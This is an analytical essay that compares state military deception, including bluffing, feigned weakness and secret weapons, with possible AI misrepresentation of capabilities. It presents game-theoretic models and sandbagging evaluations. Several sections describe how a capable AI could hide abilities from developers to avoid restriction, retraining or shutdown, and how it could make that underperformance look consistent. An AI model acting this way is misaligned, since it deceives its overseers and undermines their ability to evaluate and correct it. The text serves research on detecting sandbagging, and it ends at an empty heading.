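# Limits of the analogy between state military deception and AI misrepresentation

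## Why states misrepresent their strength, and when a lesson from them applies to AI

Governments often mislead their rivals about their own military strength, aims or willingness to fight. This misrepresentation can be a bluff, where a government tries to look stronger or more determined than it is, or feigned weakness, where it tries to look weaker or less determined. Political scientists study both because they can lead to wars that neither government would have chosen had each known the truth about the other.

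Some writers now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. They imagine humans bargaining with AI systems powerful enough to threaten them, and ask what follows if those systems can misrepresent what they can do or what they want. How much we can learn about such a case from the history of state deception depends on why states deceive. The usual explanation starts from a puzzle about war.

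### War as a failed bargain

War kills soldiers, uses up money and destroys cities, so two governments would both do better to agree beforehand on the outcome they would otherwise reach by fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to find such a deal if one always exists.

In his illustration, two parties bargain over $100, which they keep if they agree on how to split it. Either can instead go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side. Neither should accept less than $30, but every split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off than fighting. The set of deals that both sides prefer to fighting is the bargaining range. Here it is $40 wide, the sum of the two sides' costs.

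In general, let A's share of whatever is in dispute run from 0 to 1, let p be A's chance of winning a war, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and B. War is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. This range exists as long as war costs something. Even if one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, the range remains, and that side gets a better deal. The model captures differences in resolve through a and b, which are measured relative to how much each side values the prize. A state that cares little about the issue therefore has a high cost of war even if it expects few casualties.

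Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. There must be one true chance of victory, even if nobody knows it. Leaders must not prefer a coin toss for everything to a guaranteed half. And the parties must be able to divide the thing in dispute. He thinks this last assumption is more plausible than it looks, because states can add side payments or take turns. Mafia families, for example, have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. When France and Prussia disputed the Spanish throne, nobody proposed that the candidates alternate, but that was because domestic politics ruled it out.

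If each side is instead certain that it would win, war looks worth 100 − 20 = $80 to both. Neither will take less than $80, and there is only $100 to share. A range of deals better than war for both still exists, since at most one side can be right, but neither can see it. Milder optimism does less harm. With costs of $20 each, the sides stop seeing such a deal only once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 140 percent, as when each puts its chance at 70 percent.

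Sensible leaders might hold such estimates because patriotism clouds their judgement, or because war is so complicated that good analysts reach different answers from the same facts. Fearon accepts that both happen but sets them aside as failures of reasoning. Following the game theorist John Harsanyi, he holds that fully rational parties with the same information would estimate the same odds. The remaining explanation is private information, meaning what one party knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not.

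### Why they cannot simply tell each other

Private information only partly explains why wars start. Both sides lose if war starts by mistake, so both have a reason to share what they know. Fearon's contribution was to ask what stops them, and his answer is that each side also wants good terms.

A made-up case in the same dollars shows the difficulty. A and B agree that the odds are even, and A's cost of war is $20. A does not know B's cost, which has a three-in-four chance of being $40 and a one-in-four chance of being $10. A reluctant B, with the $40 cost, values war at $10 and will give way to a demand for $90. A determined B, with the $10 cost, values war at $40 and will give way only if A asks for $60 or less. If A asks for $60, it is sure to get it. If A asks for $90, it gets $90 three times in four and a war worth $30 the fourth time, which averages $75. So A asks for $90 and accepts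 a one-in-four risk of war, even though neither side has misjudged the balance of power or acted stupidly. Fearon proves that, in general, A's best demand carries some chance of war unless A's own costs are too large.

Suppose B can speak before A makes its demand. If B announced "war would cost me only $10" and A believed it, A would ask for $60 and there would be no war. But the reluctant B would make the same announcement, because it would then keep $40 instead of $10. Every kind of B would make any statement that won concessions, so A learns nothing from it and still asks for $90. Game theorists call such costless statements cheap talk. In Fearon's model, adding them changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war. He allows an exception when the parties expect similar disputes often enough for a reputation to form, because a lie in one dispute can then make the speaker less credible in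 later ones.

A state's words are more credible when backed by a costly signal, an act that observers believe because a weaker or less determined state would not think it worthwhile. Fearon lists five common ones: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in a foreign land, and creating an audience cost, which is the political damage leaders suffer at home if they make a threat and then back down. The acts that best separate determined states from reluctant ones, such as mobilisation, also tend to make war more likely, so a state may rationally run a real risk of war to show that it means what it says.

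Fearon's main historical case is the crisis of July 1914, which led to the First World War. German leaders had secretly endorsed Austria-Hungary's plans to crush Serbia, and much depended on whether Russia would fight for the Serbs. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but the warning had little effect in Berlin. Jagow, the German secretary of state, had already discounted such warnings on 18 July, when he cabled his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." It is hard to call that foolish, because a Russia planning to stand aside would have had good reason to use the same words.

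Germany misrepresented its intentions too. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, because that would have lost him Social Democratic support at home and hardened British opinion. So he hid how firmly Germany stood behind Austria, avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and pretended to go along with a British proposal for a mediation conference. Fearon suggests that this is why Grey, the British foreign secretary, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

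Historians still argue over whether German leaders wanted the war, as Fearon acknowledges. If the leaders did want it, a believable Russian warning might have changed nothing. The cables are good evidence that governments discount warnings from parties with a reason to exaggerate, but weaker evidence that this caused the war.

### Goldstein's argument about AI

The fullest application of this model to AI is *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI and Society*, 2025), in which the philosopher Simon Goldstein brings political science to a question Totschnig had already raised. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Totschnig criticized writers on AI risk for neglecting the possibility that an AI could come to see humans as a threat and set out to eliminate them.

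He writes about artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can substitute for human labour across a wide range of the economy. In his account, its goals conflict with humanity's, it can reason strategically, and it has roughly human-level power. He includes the third feature because bargaining models aren't useful for conflicts as one-sided as a person stepping on an ant-hill. He argues that conflict with such an AI could turn violent through failures of information, which include misrepresentation, or through commitment problems, where a deal fails because one side can't be trusted to keep it later.

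Goldstein first argues that AI strength is hard to estimate. Developers rate their systems with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and nobody knows how to turn a percentage of correct answers into a chance of winning a conflict. Researchers have little insight into how a system will pursue its goals, because its strategies come from training and not from a programmer. A system that behaves predictably in testing can also behave unexpectedly elsewhere. The conflict itself would be unfamiliar too. It might be over information or parts of the internet instead of land, and biological and chemical weapons may not affect machines. AI systems would make decisions far faster than people can, with effects on the outcome that are hard to foresee. There is also no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from, whereas human rivals have often fought each other before, with weapons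 both sides know.

As Goldstein sees, none of this yet amounts to a disagreement. Two parties can be equally in the dark and still agree on the odds. So he adds three further considerations:

- AI systems and humans may analyse evidence in such different ways that they reach different forecasts.
- Humans may be overconfident. People who regard AI as a docile tool will put their own chance of victory at 100 percent and see nobody to bargain with.
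- Each side has the usual incentive to bluff, and with so much uncertainty about AI capabilities to begin with, Goldstein thinks "bluffing may have a larger than usual effect."

By Fearon's standards, only the bluffing is a strategic problem between rational parties. Different methods of analysis and human overconfidence are limits on reasoning, the kind of problem he set aside. They may matter just as much in practice, but they call for different remedies. Better forecasting would help with overconfidence but would do little about a party that is deliberately hiding something.

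The claim about bluffing conflates two kinds of uncertainty. One side can bluff only if it knows something the other does not. If no one has ever fought such a war, the AI knows no more than humans do about how it would go, so it has no private knowledge of that to misrepresent. The opacity of AI systems is more relevant, because a system might have a plan or a skill that its developers have not found. Goldstein expects advanced systems to know their own capabilities, but how much they know beyond what their developers know is an empirical question, and the strength of his argument about bluffing depends on the answer.

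Fearon's result about cheap talk holds however uncertain the listener is. If every kind of AI would gain from the same boast, a wider range of possible strengths does not make the boast more believable. Greater uncertainty does matter for displays. A human government that saw an AI system do something impressive would have little background for judging whether the feat was typical or staged, and a convincing display could shift its estimate a long way. So Goldstein is probably right about bluffs that come with some apparent proof, and less so about bare claims.

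### Is there an AI party at all?

In Fearon's model, each of the two sides acts like one person. This assumption is necessary because a concession secures peace only if the party that receives it still wants the same things afterwards and can hold its own members to the deal. The model therefore applies to AI only if the AI side has stable goals and can act together.

The obvious objection is that present AI systems are not such a party, and that there is nobody to sign or enforce a treaty. A developer runs many copies of one model at once, for different customers and under instructions that change with each task, while other companies run unrelated models. Even copies that work together on a task may not share any purpose that outlasts it.

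Goldstein gives two answers to one part of this, the lack of an AI government. The first is that AI systems could form one, starting with strikes at companies that employ AI workers, then pooled funding for research that benefits AI systems, then voting procedures, then mutual protection and eventually taxes backed by force. The second is that they would not need one, since most wars today are civil wars and loosely organised guerrilla forces have fought states. He means the argument to cover one very capable system acting alone, a swarm of identical weaker ones acting in concert, and a union or corporation of different systems bound by agreements, because in his view the argument depends on the structure of the game they are playing.

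Being made up of many agents does not by itself stop an AI system from counting as one party in the model, since states are made up of ministries, armies and parliaments. Treating a state as a single mind was always a simplification. Fearon says that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject, and he admits that audience costs fall outside a strictly unitary model because they presuppose leaders who answer to a public. *The state as a model for AI control and alignment*, a philosophical paper, goes further, arguing that the best candidates for superintelligence are systems of many agents, which resemble states because states also combine different intelligences in pursuit of superhuman goals.

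The reply gives much weaker support for the assumption that AI systems have stable goals. Goldstein argues that AI systems will have goals, since companies are trying to build systems that pursue them, and that almost any goal gives a system some reason to want power and resources. But this doesn't guarantee that two copies working on different tasks will have the same goals, or that the next version of a model will keep the last one's. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that alignment, the match between a system's goals and its developers' intentions, can no longer be treated as a property of an isolated model and has to be understood in relation to the environment where the system acts. If they are right, an AI may have no single set of goals for a rival to discover or for the AI to hide.

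Some people don't see AI risk as a negotiation. One reader who responded to *Will AI and humanity go to war*, Goldstein's introduction to his paper on the forum LessWrong, thought AI catastrophe was more like a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can bargain with. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a different danger, in which AI gradually replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and government until people have lost their influence over all three. This could happen without a crisis or a rival making demands. The bargaining model and the history of military bluffing don't apply to either case.

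The comparison therefore applies only to AI systems, alone or in groups, whose aims last long enough to make a deal meaningful. Whether such systems will exist is a separate question. Even if a lesson from 1914 holds for them, it may be irrelevant to everything else that could go wrong with AI.

### When a difference defeats a lesson

Even if such a party exists, it would differ from a state in countless ways. For example, it has no territory, and its developer can copy it. Assessing the analogy therefore requires a criterion for which differences matter.

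Counting similarities and differences does not show whether a lesson applies to AI. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) chart ten things that AI and nuclear weapons share and ten that apply only to AI, and judge the differences more significant overall. Some of these items clearly bear on whether nuclear-style controls would work for AI. For example, inspectors can notice centrifuges and reactors moving across a border, while a released model can spread almost freely. Other items, such as AI's resemblance to human intelligence, have no clear bearing on controls. The difference in how easily the two spread would be a strong argument even if it were the only entry on the chart.

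The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) surveys philosophers of science's long-running work on this problem. An analogical argument uses similarities between a fairly well-understood source and a less familiar target to draw a conclusion about the target. Not every shared feature supports the conclusion. For example, Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same formal rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but this similarity gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

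In 1966, Mary Hesse moved attention from the resemblances between two cases to the causal relations within each. In her view, a feature can be carried from one case (the source) to another (the target) only if, in the source, it is causally connected to the features the two cases share. The target must also not be known to lack any property essential to the source. For example, physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a fluid. Hesse held that this analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow.

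Her critics asked what a difference had to be essential to. A box has one more dimension than a rectangle, and that looks like an essential difference. Even so, the fact that a square encloses the most area of any rectangle with a given perimeter is a good reason to suspect that a cube encloses the most volume of any box with a given surface area. In 2010, Paul Bartha proposed starting with the particular connection that the argument relies on in the source, which might be a cause or a mathematical proof. The next steps are to list what that connection depends on and check whether the target is known to lack any of it. He calls such a lack a critical disanalogy.

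The lessons of military history rest on causes, so Bartha's procedure reduces to a simple test for them. **A difference between states and AI systems defeats a lesson only if it removes a condition on which the lesson's causal mechanism depends.** The conclusion of a defeated lesson may still be true of AI for some other reason, but the history of states no longer supports it. Often nobody yet knows whether the condition holds. A condition can also weaken without disappearing, as when a cost is smaller for AI systems than for states, and the lesson then weakens too.

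John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general rule can certify analogies. He thinks whether an analogy holds depends on facts specific to the case. That seems right, and it is compatible with the test, which only narrows down which of those facts to look for. The test also fits the view in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey of 55 analogies for AI, that an analogy is never simply wrong, only more or less suitable for a given purpose.

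The lesson of the Russian warning is that claims about one's own strength or resolve do not persuade a rival when the claimant risks and gives up nothing by making them. The mechanism depends on four conditions.

1. The speaker knows something about itself that the listener does not.
2. The speaker would get better terms if the listener believed the claim.
3. The claim costs no more to make when it is false than when it is true.
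4. The listener has no independent way to check it.

Humans are living creatures and AI systems run on silicon, but this difference affects none of the four, so the lesson still applies. If an AI system would gain by exaggerating its strength, its boasts are as unreliable as those from St. Petersburg, and for the same reason. The difference does matter elsewhere. Goldstein gives it as one reason the odds of a conflict are hard to estimate, and it is relevant there because it affects which weapons would be effective. Since the same fact can be irrelevant to one lesson and central to another, no single list of similarities and differences can serve for every lesson.

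The lesson that expensive preparations reveal resolve applies to an AI system only if the system itself bears the expense. When a government mobilises an army, observers take it more seriously because it has spent money and manpower that a government with little will to fight would have kept. Suppose an AI system makes an impressive show of force by using a great deal of computing time, and its developer pays the bill. The display may be as expensive as a mobilisation, but a system with no will to resist could have put on the same show, because the developer bore the expense. A human negotiator who took the spending as evidence that the system was serious would be wrongly assuming that the system had borne the expense itself.

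The display would again be a credible signal if the system had its own computing time and gave up something it wanted in order to produce the display. The negotiator would have to find out whose resources were used before inferring anything from the display's size.

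## Pretending to be strong and pretending to be weak

A government that pretends to be strong hopes its rival will concede more. Pretending to be weak is harder to explain. In Fearon's model, a rival offers less to a government it believes is weaker, so a strong government that hid its strength would seem to give up good terms for nothing. China hid its strength in the autumn of 1950, and one explanation is that it wanted its rival to stay unprepared.

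### China's hidden army in Korea

By late September 1950 North Korea's army had collapsed. The American government had to decide whether the United Nations forces should stop at the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas, or continue north and unify the country. The main worry was that China would intervene. American officials looked for the preparations China would have had to make if it seriously intended to intervene, and didn't find them.

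In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2009) lists the missing signs that China would attack. China had sent no large force south of the Yalu River, its border with Korea. It had not prepared Beijing for air raids or mobilised its economy, and it had let the best moment for an attack pass, just after the American landing at Inchon. It issued warnings through its own press and a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted. At one point it softened its demand, saying that South Korean troops could cross the 38th parallel as long as American troops did not.

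In late November the American command still estimated that there were about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" in Korea, against more than 440,000 UN troops. China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea without American aircraft detecting them. The soldiers marched along mountain roads and spent the days under camouflage. Any unit that had to move in daylight froze when a plane came over, and officers had authority to shoot a man who didn't. On 24 November General MacArthur launched an offensive intended to bring his soldiers home by Christmas, and a mass Chinese counter-attack shattered it.

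The strategist Thomas Schelling found it hard to understand why China chose a surprise attack in Korea, which had "stunning tactical advantages but no prospect of deterrence." If China had entered early and openly, the UN command might have been content with what it had already won. The tactical advantages explain the choice only if China preferred fighting over Korea to keeping the Americans away by threat alone, which Slantchev thinks very doubtful.

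His own answer is that the Chinese army's strength depended on what the Americans knew about it. China had no defence against American air power and had tried hard to get Soviet air cover. If American pilots had seen the army assembling, they could have destroyed much of it before it fought, and Washington could have sent more forces. An open deployment might have deterred the Americans, but if it hadn't, China would have had to fight a much worse war.

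### Why a strong side might ask for less

In Fearon's model, each side has a fixed chance of winning, whatever the other side believes. In Slantchev's, that chance depends on how well the opponent prepares, which depends on what the opponent believes. A challenger (he) knows whether he is strong or weak. He demands a share of a prize worth 1, and an opponent (she) accepts or refuses. If she refuses, she decides whether to arm, which means mobilising extra forces at a cost of k, and then they fight. The challenger's chance of winning depends on whether he is strong and whether she arms, so it takes one of four values. The numbers here are only an illustration.

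| | She does not arm | She arms |
|---|---|---|
| Weak challenger | wn = 0.30 | wa = 0.25 |
| Strong challenger | sn = 0.70 | sa = 0.45 |

Let her cost of arming, k, be 0.10. Arming against a weak challenger lowers his chance of winning by wn − wa, or 0.05, which is less than the cost. Arming against a strong one lowers it by sn − sa, or 0.25, which is well above the cost. So she wants to arm only if he is strong, but she doesn't know whether he is.

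Let q be her belief, after hearing his demand, that he is strong. Arming then gains her 0.25q + 0.05(1 − q) on average. This is more than k when q exceeds

(k − (wn − wa)) / ((sn − sa) − (wn − wa)) = (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.25.

A strong challenger who keeps his opponent's suspicion at 25 percent or below would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war. If she becomes more suspicious than that, she arms and his chance falls to 45 percent.

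He still has the usual reason to look strong, because she concedes more to a strong challenger. Suppose war costs each side 0.10. She will accept any demand up to 0.40 if she is certain he is weak, and up to 0.65 if she is certain he is strong. At exactly 25 percent suspicion, she will accept up to 0.50.

A demand for 0.65 must carry some risk of war, though, because otherwise weak challengers would make it too and she would stop believing it. In the outcome that Slantchev calls a feint equilibrium, she refuses the large demand half the time and fights fully armed. The strong challenger then gets 0.65 half the time and a war worth 0.35 the other half, which averages 0.50. The moderate demand that weak challengers make also gets him 0.50, for certain. Since both demands are worth the same to him, he sometimes makes the large one and sometimes makes the moderate one to pass as weak.

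How often a strong challenger can feign weakness depends on how many weak challengers there are. If she starts out thinking that strong and weak are equally likely, he can do so one time in three. Strong challengers then make exactly a quarter of the moderate demands she hears, and she would arm if their share were any larger. If she starts out 80 percent sure that he is strong, he can feign weakness only one time in twelve.

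In this model, the strong side deceives less when surprise is worth more. If its chance against an unprepared opponent rises from 70 to 80 percent, the opponent has more to fear from being caught out, so she arms at about 17 percent suspicion instead of 25. With even starting odds, the strong side then feigns weakness one time in five instead of one in three. Deception increases when arming is a heavier burden for her. At k = 0.12, she tolerates 35 percent suspicion, and the strong side feigns weakness slightly more than half the time.

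With war costs of 0.10, she always accepts the moderate demand, so the feint ends in a settlement and the strong side never uses its surprise. Korea ended differently, and the model can produce that ending if the cost of war is low enough. At a cost of 0.02 each, the largest demand she will accept without arming is 0.42, but a strong challenger expects 0.43 from fighting her even when she is fully armed. He will then make the moderate demand only to lure her into war, and only if there is some chance that she will refuse it and fight unprepared, which would be worth 0.68 to him.

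This is also the least secure part of the theory. Slantchev builds a second version in which both sides choose how hard to fight, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. He proves that the challenger's opponent fights harder the more she suspects the challenger is strong. This supports the basic idea, because the benefit of seeming weak now follows from sensible behaviour on both sides instead of being assumed. But luring no longer occurs in the second version. Slantchev conjectures, without proof, that this is due to the particular formula for fighting, and he may be right. Both versions also have other equilibria, including some where strong challengers always reveal themselves. The model therefore shows that feigning weakness can be rational, but gives little evidence of how common it is.

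The history is uncertain too. Some scholars think China's threats were credible and Washington misjudged them, while others think China wanted the war. Slantchev rejects both views, but he accepts that by November only open Soviet support may have been enough to deter the Americans. If so, China lost nothing by being secretive at that point, and there was no dilemma for his model to explain.

Even with these doubts, the model undermines a common inference, because a strong party may choose not to send a costly signal that it could send. American officials reasoned that China was probably not determined, since a determined China would have sent such a signal to prove it.

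Feigning weakness can also stop the deceiver from learning how strong his opponent is. If she becomes overconfident and takes a risky step to show her resolve, he can't treat her confidence as evidence of strength, because his deception created it. He therefore ignores her signal, and the two sides may find out the truth only by fighting.

Bluffing is therefore worthwhile if a rival who sees strength responds with concessions, while feigning weakness is worthwhile if she would respond with preparations that make the strength less useful. Slantchev thinks his mechanism covers any threat that might provoke such preparations, and he suggests it could explain secret defensive alliances. An attacker who doesn't know about an alliance isn't deterred by it, but also won't arm against it.

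### When governments show a secret weapon

Some weapons are more sensitive to discovery than an army is. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) distinguish ordinary weapons from what they call clandestine capabilities. A new tank still works after the enemy hears about it, but a method of disabling North Korean missiles by cyberattack may stop working entirely, because North Korea can fix the flaw. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. When a spy ring told the Soviets, they took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of its tracking ability.

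A weapon kept secret deters nobody. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy all life after a nuclear attack but tells no one about it. Announcing a capability without demonstrating it would provide only weak evidence, as Russia's warnings did in 1914, because a bluffing state could say the same thing. Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, described his department's policy in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

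Most earlier scholars expected governments to almost always conceal this sort of capability. Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that this expectation is too strong for long peacetime rivalries, where impressing other governments has value year after year. They expect a government to be more willing to reveal a capability if it could get the same advantage in another way and if it doubts that the rival can respond effectively.

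Two cases from their earlier article show the difference. According to East German intelligence sources, in the early 1980s the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command, including the command of nuclear forces. The Americans kept it secret because it would have been very valuable in a war and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying. This revealed that the Americans could listen in, but they had other ways of doing so, and the Soviet air defence forces were a slow bureaucracy that would probably resist expensive changes.

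Their main evidence is a long case study of Cold War submarine hunting, which they think confirms both predictions. The study covers only one field of one rivalry, and secrecy was unusually important in that field.

The naval strategist Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that governments don't have to choose between hiding a capability and showing it. A navy can convince others that it can hit ships from far away while keeping the missile's technical details secret. Green and Long disagree with Holmes mostly about emphasis, because they had already described a similar case. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked and apparently fed them false information about how they worked. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft.

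His other, stronger objection to secrecy is that it can make the hidden weapon less effective. Crews can't practise with a weapon under realistic conditions if nobody is allowed to see it, and a weapon they have never practised with may perform badly or not at all.

Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, discuss another consideration, the risk that the technology spreads. A demonstration aimed at one rival may also show other countries what they could build, which would be a reason for secrecy even if the rival were slow to respond.

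Governments may also reveal secrets during a crisis, when they have less time to benefit from a good impression. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu write in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* that a government may reveal a weapon as a substitute for force, to reduce the risk in a confrontation where each side is daring the other to back down, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. In all three cases, the government expects the other side to become more cautious. If it expected the other side to build a defence in time, it would do better to keep the weapon hidden.

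### What an AI system would gain from each

Whether an AI system would do better to bluff or to feign weakness depends on how humans respond when they believe it is powerful. In the conflicts that Goldstein imagines, a system could win concessions by exaggerating its strength. But a developer who discovers that a model has a dangerous ability can restrict, retrain or turn off the model. These responses are preparations in the sense of Slantchev's model, and if the developer is likely to choose them, the system does better to look weak.

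Feigning weakness makes sense only when the cost of these countermeasures is neither too low nor too high. With the chances of victory used above, an opponent whose cost of arming is below 0.05 will arm even against a weak challenger, so nobody gains by looking weak. If arming costs her more than 0.25, she never arms, and a strong challenger has nothing to fear from showing his strength. The same should hold for AI. If developers restricted every system, a capable one couldn't avoid restriction by seeming harmless. But restricting a useful model means losing its work and the income from it, so developers would prefer to do it only when they have a specific reason, and a capable system has something to gain by not giving them one.

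Green and Long's two considerations suggest that a system would hide some abilities and not others. Suppose a system had found a software flaw that nobody else knew about. The system might have no substitute for the flaw, and engineers could repair it within days, so the system would have the same reasons to conceal the flaw as the Americans had with CANOPY WING. It would have less reason to hide general programming skill, because users see that skill every day, competing models have it too, and a developer is unlikely to withdraw a product because it programs well.

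A developer is more likely to withdraw a product that programs badly. A system that wanted to stay in use would therefore want to look good at the work people pay for and bad at whatever would get it restricted. It might exaggerate some abilities and hide others, perhaps within the same set of tests, so it would be a mistake to ask which of the two AI systems do in general.

The point about practice also applies to AI systems. A system that always concealed a skill might never find out whether the skill works outside a test, unless it could rehearse unobserved.

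All of this assumes a system that has lasting aims and knows more about its own abilities than its developer does. A system that lacks both can still get a misleadingly low score because the testers asked the wrong questions or gave it poor tools. Holmes gives a military counterpart from the strategist Edward Luttwak. Soviet warships carried their missiles and antennae on deck and looked formidable, while the better American ships kept their missiles inside the hull and looked unimpressive. The American designers weren't feigning weakness, but an observer who judged by appearances would still have underrated their ships.

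### A model in which every capable AI hides

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to tests of AI. The preprint is mainly about whether humans can stay on good terms with AI systems that no longer need them, but it includes a short three-step game about sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test of one's abilities.

1. Chance decides whether an AI is highly capable and, independently, whether it is misaligned. Humans benefit from keeping an aligned AI running, and they lose by keeping one that is both misaligned and highly capable.
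2. An AI of low capability can only show low capability. A highly capable one can show what it can do, or hide it at a cost of ζ. Testing exposes a hider with probability η.
3. Humans see how capable the AI appears to be and nothing about its aims. They either halt it, which gives everyone zero, or let it continue, which is worth V to the AI.

Mohseni also assumes that highly capable AIs are not too common, and that humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable because the harm from the misaligned ones outweighs the benefit from the rest. Under these conditions, if ζ is less than (1 − η)V, every highly capable AI hides its capability, whatever its aims. This holds in every equilibrium where nobody chooses at random.

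Humans halt an AI that scores high, so a capable AI that performs honestly gains nothing. If it hides its ability, it escapes detection with probability 1 − η and gains V, but it loses ζ whether or not it is detected. Suppose V is 10 and ζ is 1. If a test catches 80 percent of hiders, hiding still has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, compared with zero for performing honestly. Hiding becomes a losing choice only if the detection rate exceeds 90 percent. Whether testers can detect sandbagging that reliably depends on what they can inspect.

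The assumption that capable AIs are uncommon plays the same role as the supply of weak challengers in Slantchev's model. Humans let low scorers continue because most of them really are limited. If humans gain 5 from an AI of low capability and lose 10 on average from a highly capable one, and testing catches half of all hiders, they will keep trusting low scores as long as no more than half of AIs are highly capable. Beyond that, a low score no longer reassures them enough, and not all highly capable AIs can be expected to hide.

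The two models differ in how often strong parties hide their strength. Slantchev's strong challenger hides his only some of the time, because revealing it might win him a larger share. In Mohseni's game, no capable AI has a reason to reveal its strength, because a rule that halts every system above some level of ability removes any reward for doing so.

The result also means that we learn nothing about an AI's aims by catching it hiding its abilities. Suppose one in ten highly capable AIs is misaligned, and testers catch a highly capable AI sandbagging. Because all highly capable AIs sandbag and are equally likely to be caught, the chance that this one is misaligned is still one in ten. Sandbagging would be evidence about an AI's aims only if misaligned and aligned AIs did it at different rates.

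This surprising conclusion depends heavily on what Mohseni means by an aligned AI. His aligned AI cares about how well humans do, but it also values continuing for its own sake, just as a misaligned one does. It therefore has more reason to hide, because it expects humans to benefit if it survives. Suppose this benefit is worth another 10 to it, making continuing worth 20 in all. If testing catches 92 percent of hiders, a misaligned AI will not hide, since 0.08 × 10 is less than the 1 it loses by hiding. An aligned one still will, since 0.08 × 20 is more. In that narrow range of detection rates, sandbagging would be evidence of good intentions.

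Many people would deny that an AI is aligned if it deceives its overseers to stay in operation. They would expect an aligned system to value honesty, or to accept that humans should decide whether it runs, even when it thinks their decision is wrong. In the game, such a system faces a very large penalty for hiding. Some aligned AIs would then perform honestly and accept being halted, so concealment would again be evidence of misalignment. If misaligned AIs always hid and aligned ones hid half the time, the chance that a detected hider is misaligned would rise from 10 percent to about 18 percent.

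The proposition shows that we can infer hostile aims from hidden abilities only if we also assume that a well-meaning system would have behaved differently. Training a model to be honest gives a developer some grounds for that assumption, and stronger grounds than training it only to be helpful. The proposition doesn't show that concealment is harmless or that it could never be evidence of hostile aims. Whatever its aims, a system caught hiding its abilities has misled the people responsible for it, which is a good reason to stop relying on its other test results.

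Mohseni concludes that developers should not decide whether to halt an AI based on its capability alone. If they could also recognise good aims, an aligned system could show its full ability and keep running. But a misaligned system would also want to pass a test of aims, and it could lie if asked what it wants. The proposal therefore needs a test that a misaligned system can't pass by imitating an aligned one.

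### Underperformance in tests

Some of what the theory requires already exists. Mohseni, citing van der Weij and colleagues, notes that people can make language models deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported in December 2024 that models underperformed when a high score would have unwelcome consequences. Apollo and OpenAI reported the same kind of behaviour in September 2025.

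A basic test for feigned weakness compares a model's scores on similar questions with and without information that a high score will lead to something unwelcome. If the score falls only when the model has that information, lack of ability is a poor explanation, because the same model did better without it. The drop is evidence that the model can connect its score to what will happen afterwards and act on that connection, both of which feigning weakness requires.

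Sandbagging tests that give a model a reason to deliberately underperform are only weak evidence of what models do when nobody has arranged the situation. The testers chose a consequence for scoring well and put it where the model would read it. In some tests they may also have given the model a goal that the consequence threatens. The resulting rate measures how often a model underperforms under those instructions, not how often models sandbag in ordinary tests. Similarly, officers' behaviour in a war game can't be used to estimate the annual probability of war.

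The reason for a low score can also be unclear. A model told that high scores lead to retraining might score low to avoid retraining, or because it takes the notice as a hint that its users want a low score. Varying the consequence is one way to separate these explanations. A model protecting some aim should do worse when a high score threatens that aim and better when a high score serves it. A model that merely follows hints about the desired score should follow them in both cases. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, complicates this further because a model may behave differently when a scenario looks artificial.

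Even a clear result would not show whether the aim lasts. China's leaders had the same aim in November 1950 as in October, so it made sense for them to accept a worse bargaining position in exchange for surprise later. A model that underperforms to protect a goal it received a few paragraphs earlier may not have that goal in its next conversation. Its behaviour would still be a serious problem for anyone relying on the test score, but the model would lack the lasting aim that bargaining theory requires.

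These experiments also don't show whether a model could feign weakness well. Slantchev's strong challenger escapes notice because he makes exactly the same demand as a weak one. An AI would similarly have to fail as a less capable system does, missing hard questions more often than easy ones and staying consistent across related tasks. A sudden drop in an otherwise excellent record could expose the deception, much as marching by day would have exposed China's soldiers to the Americans.

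## What a failed bluff costs a government and what it costs an AI

A government whose bluff fails has to fight a war it did not want or back down in public. Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about how much backing down hurts a leader at home, because many think fear of this penalty makes a government's threats believable. An AI system has no voters or party colleagues to fear. If the penalty matters as much as these scholars think, an AI system's threats should be much harder to believe than a government's.

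### How a public threat ties a leader's hands

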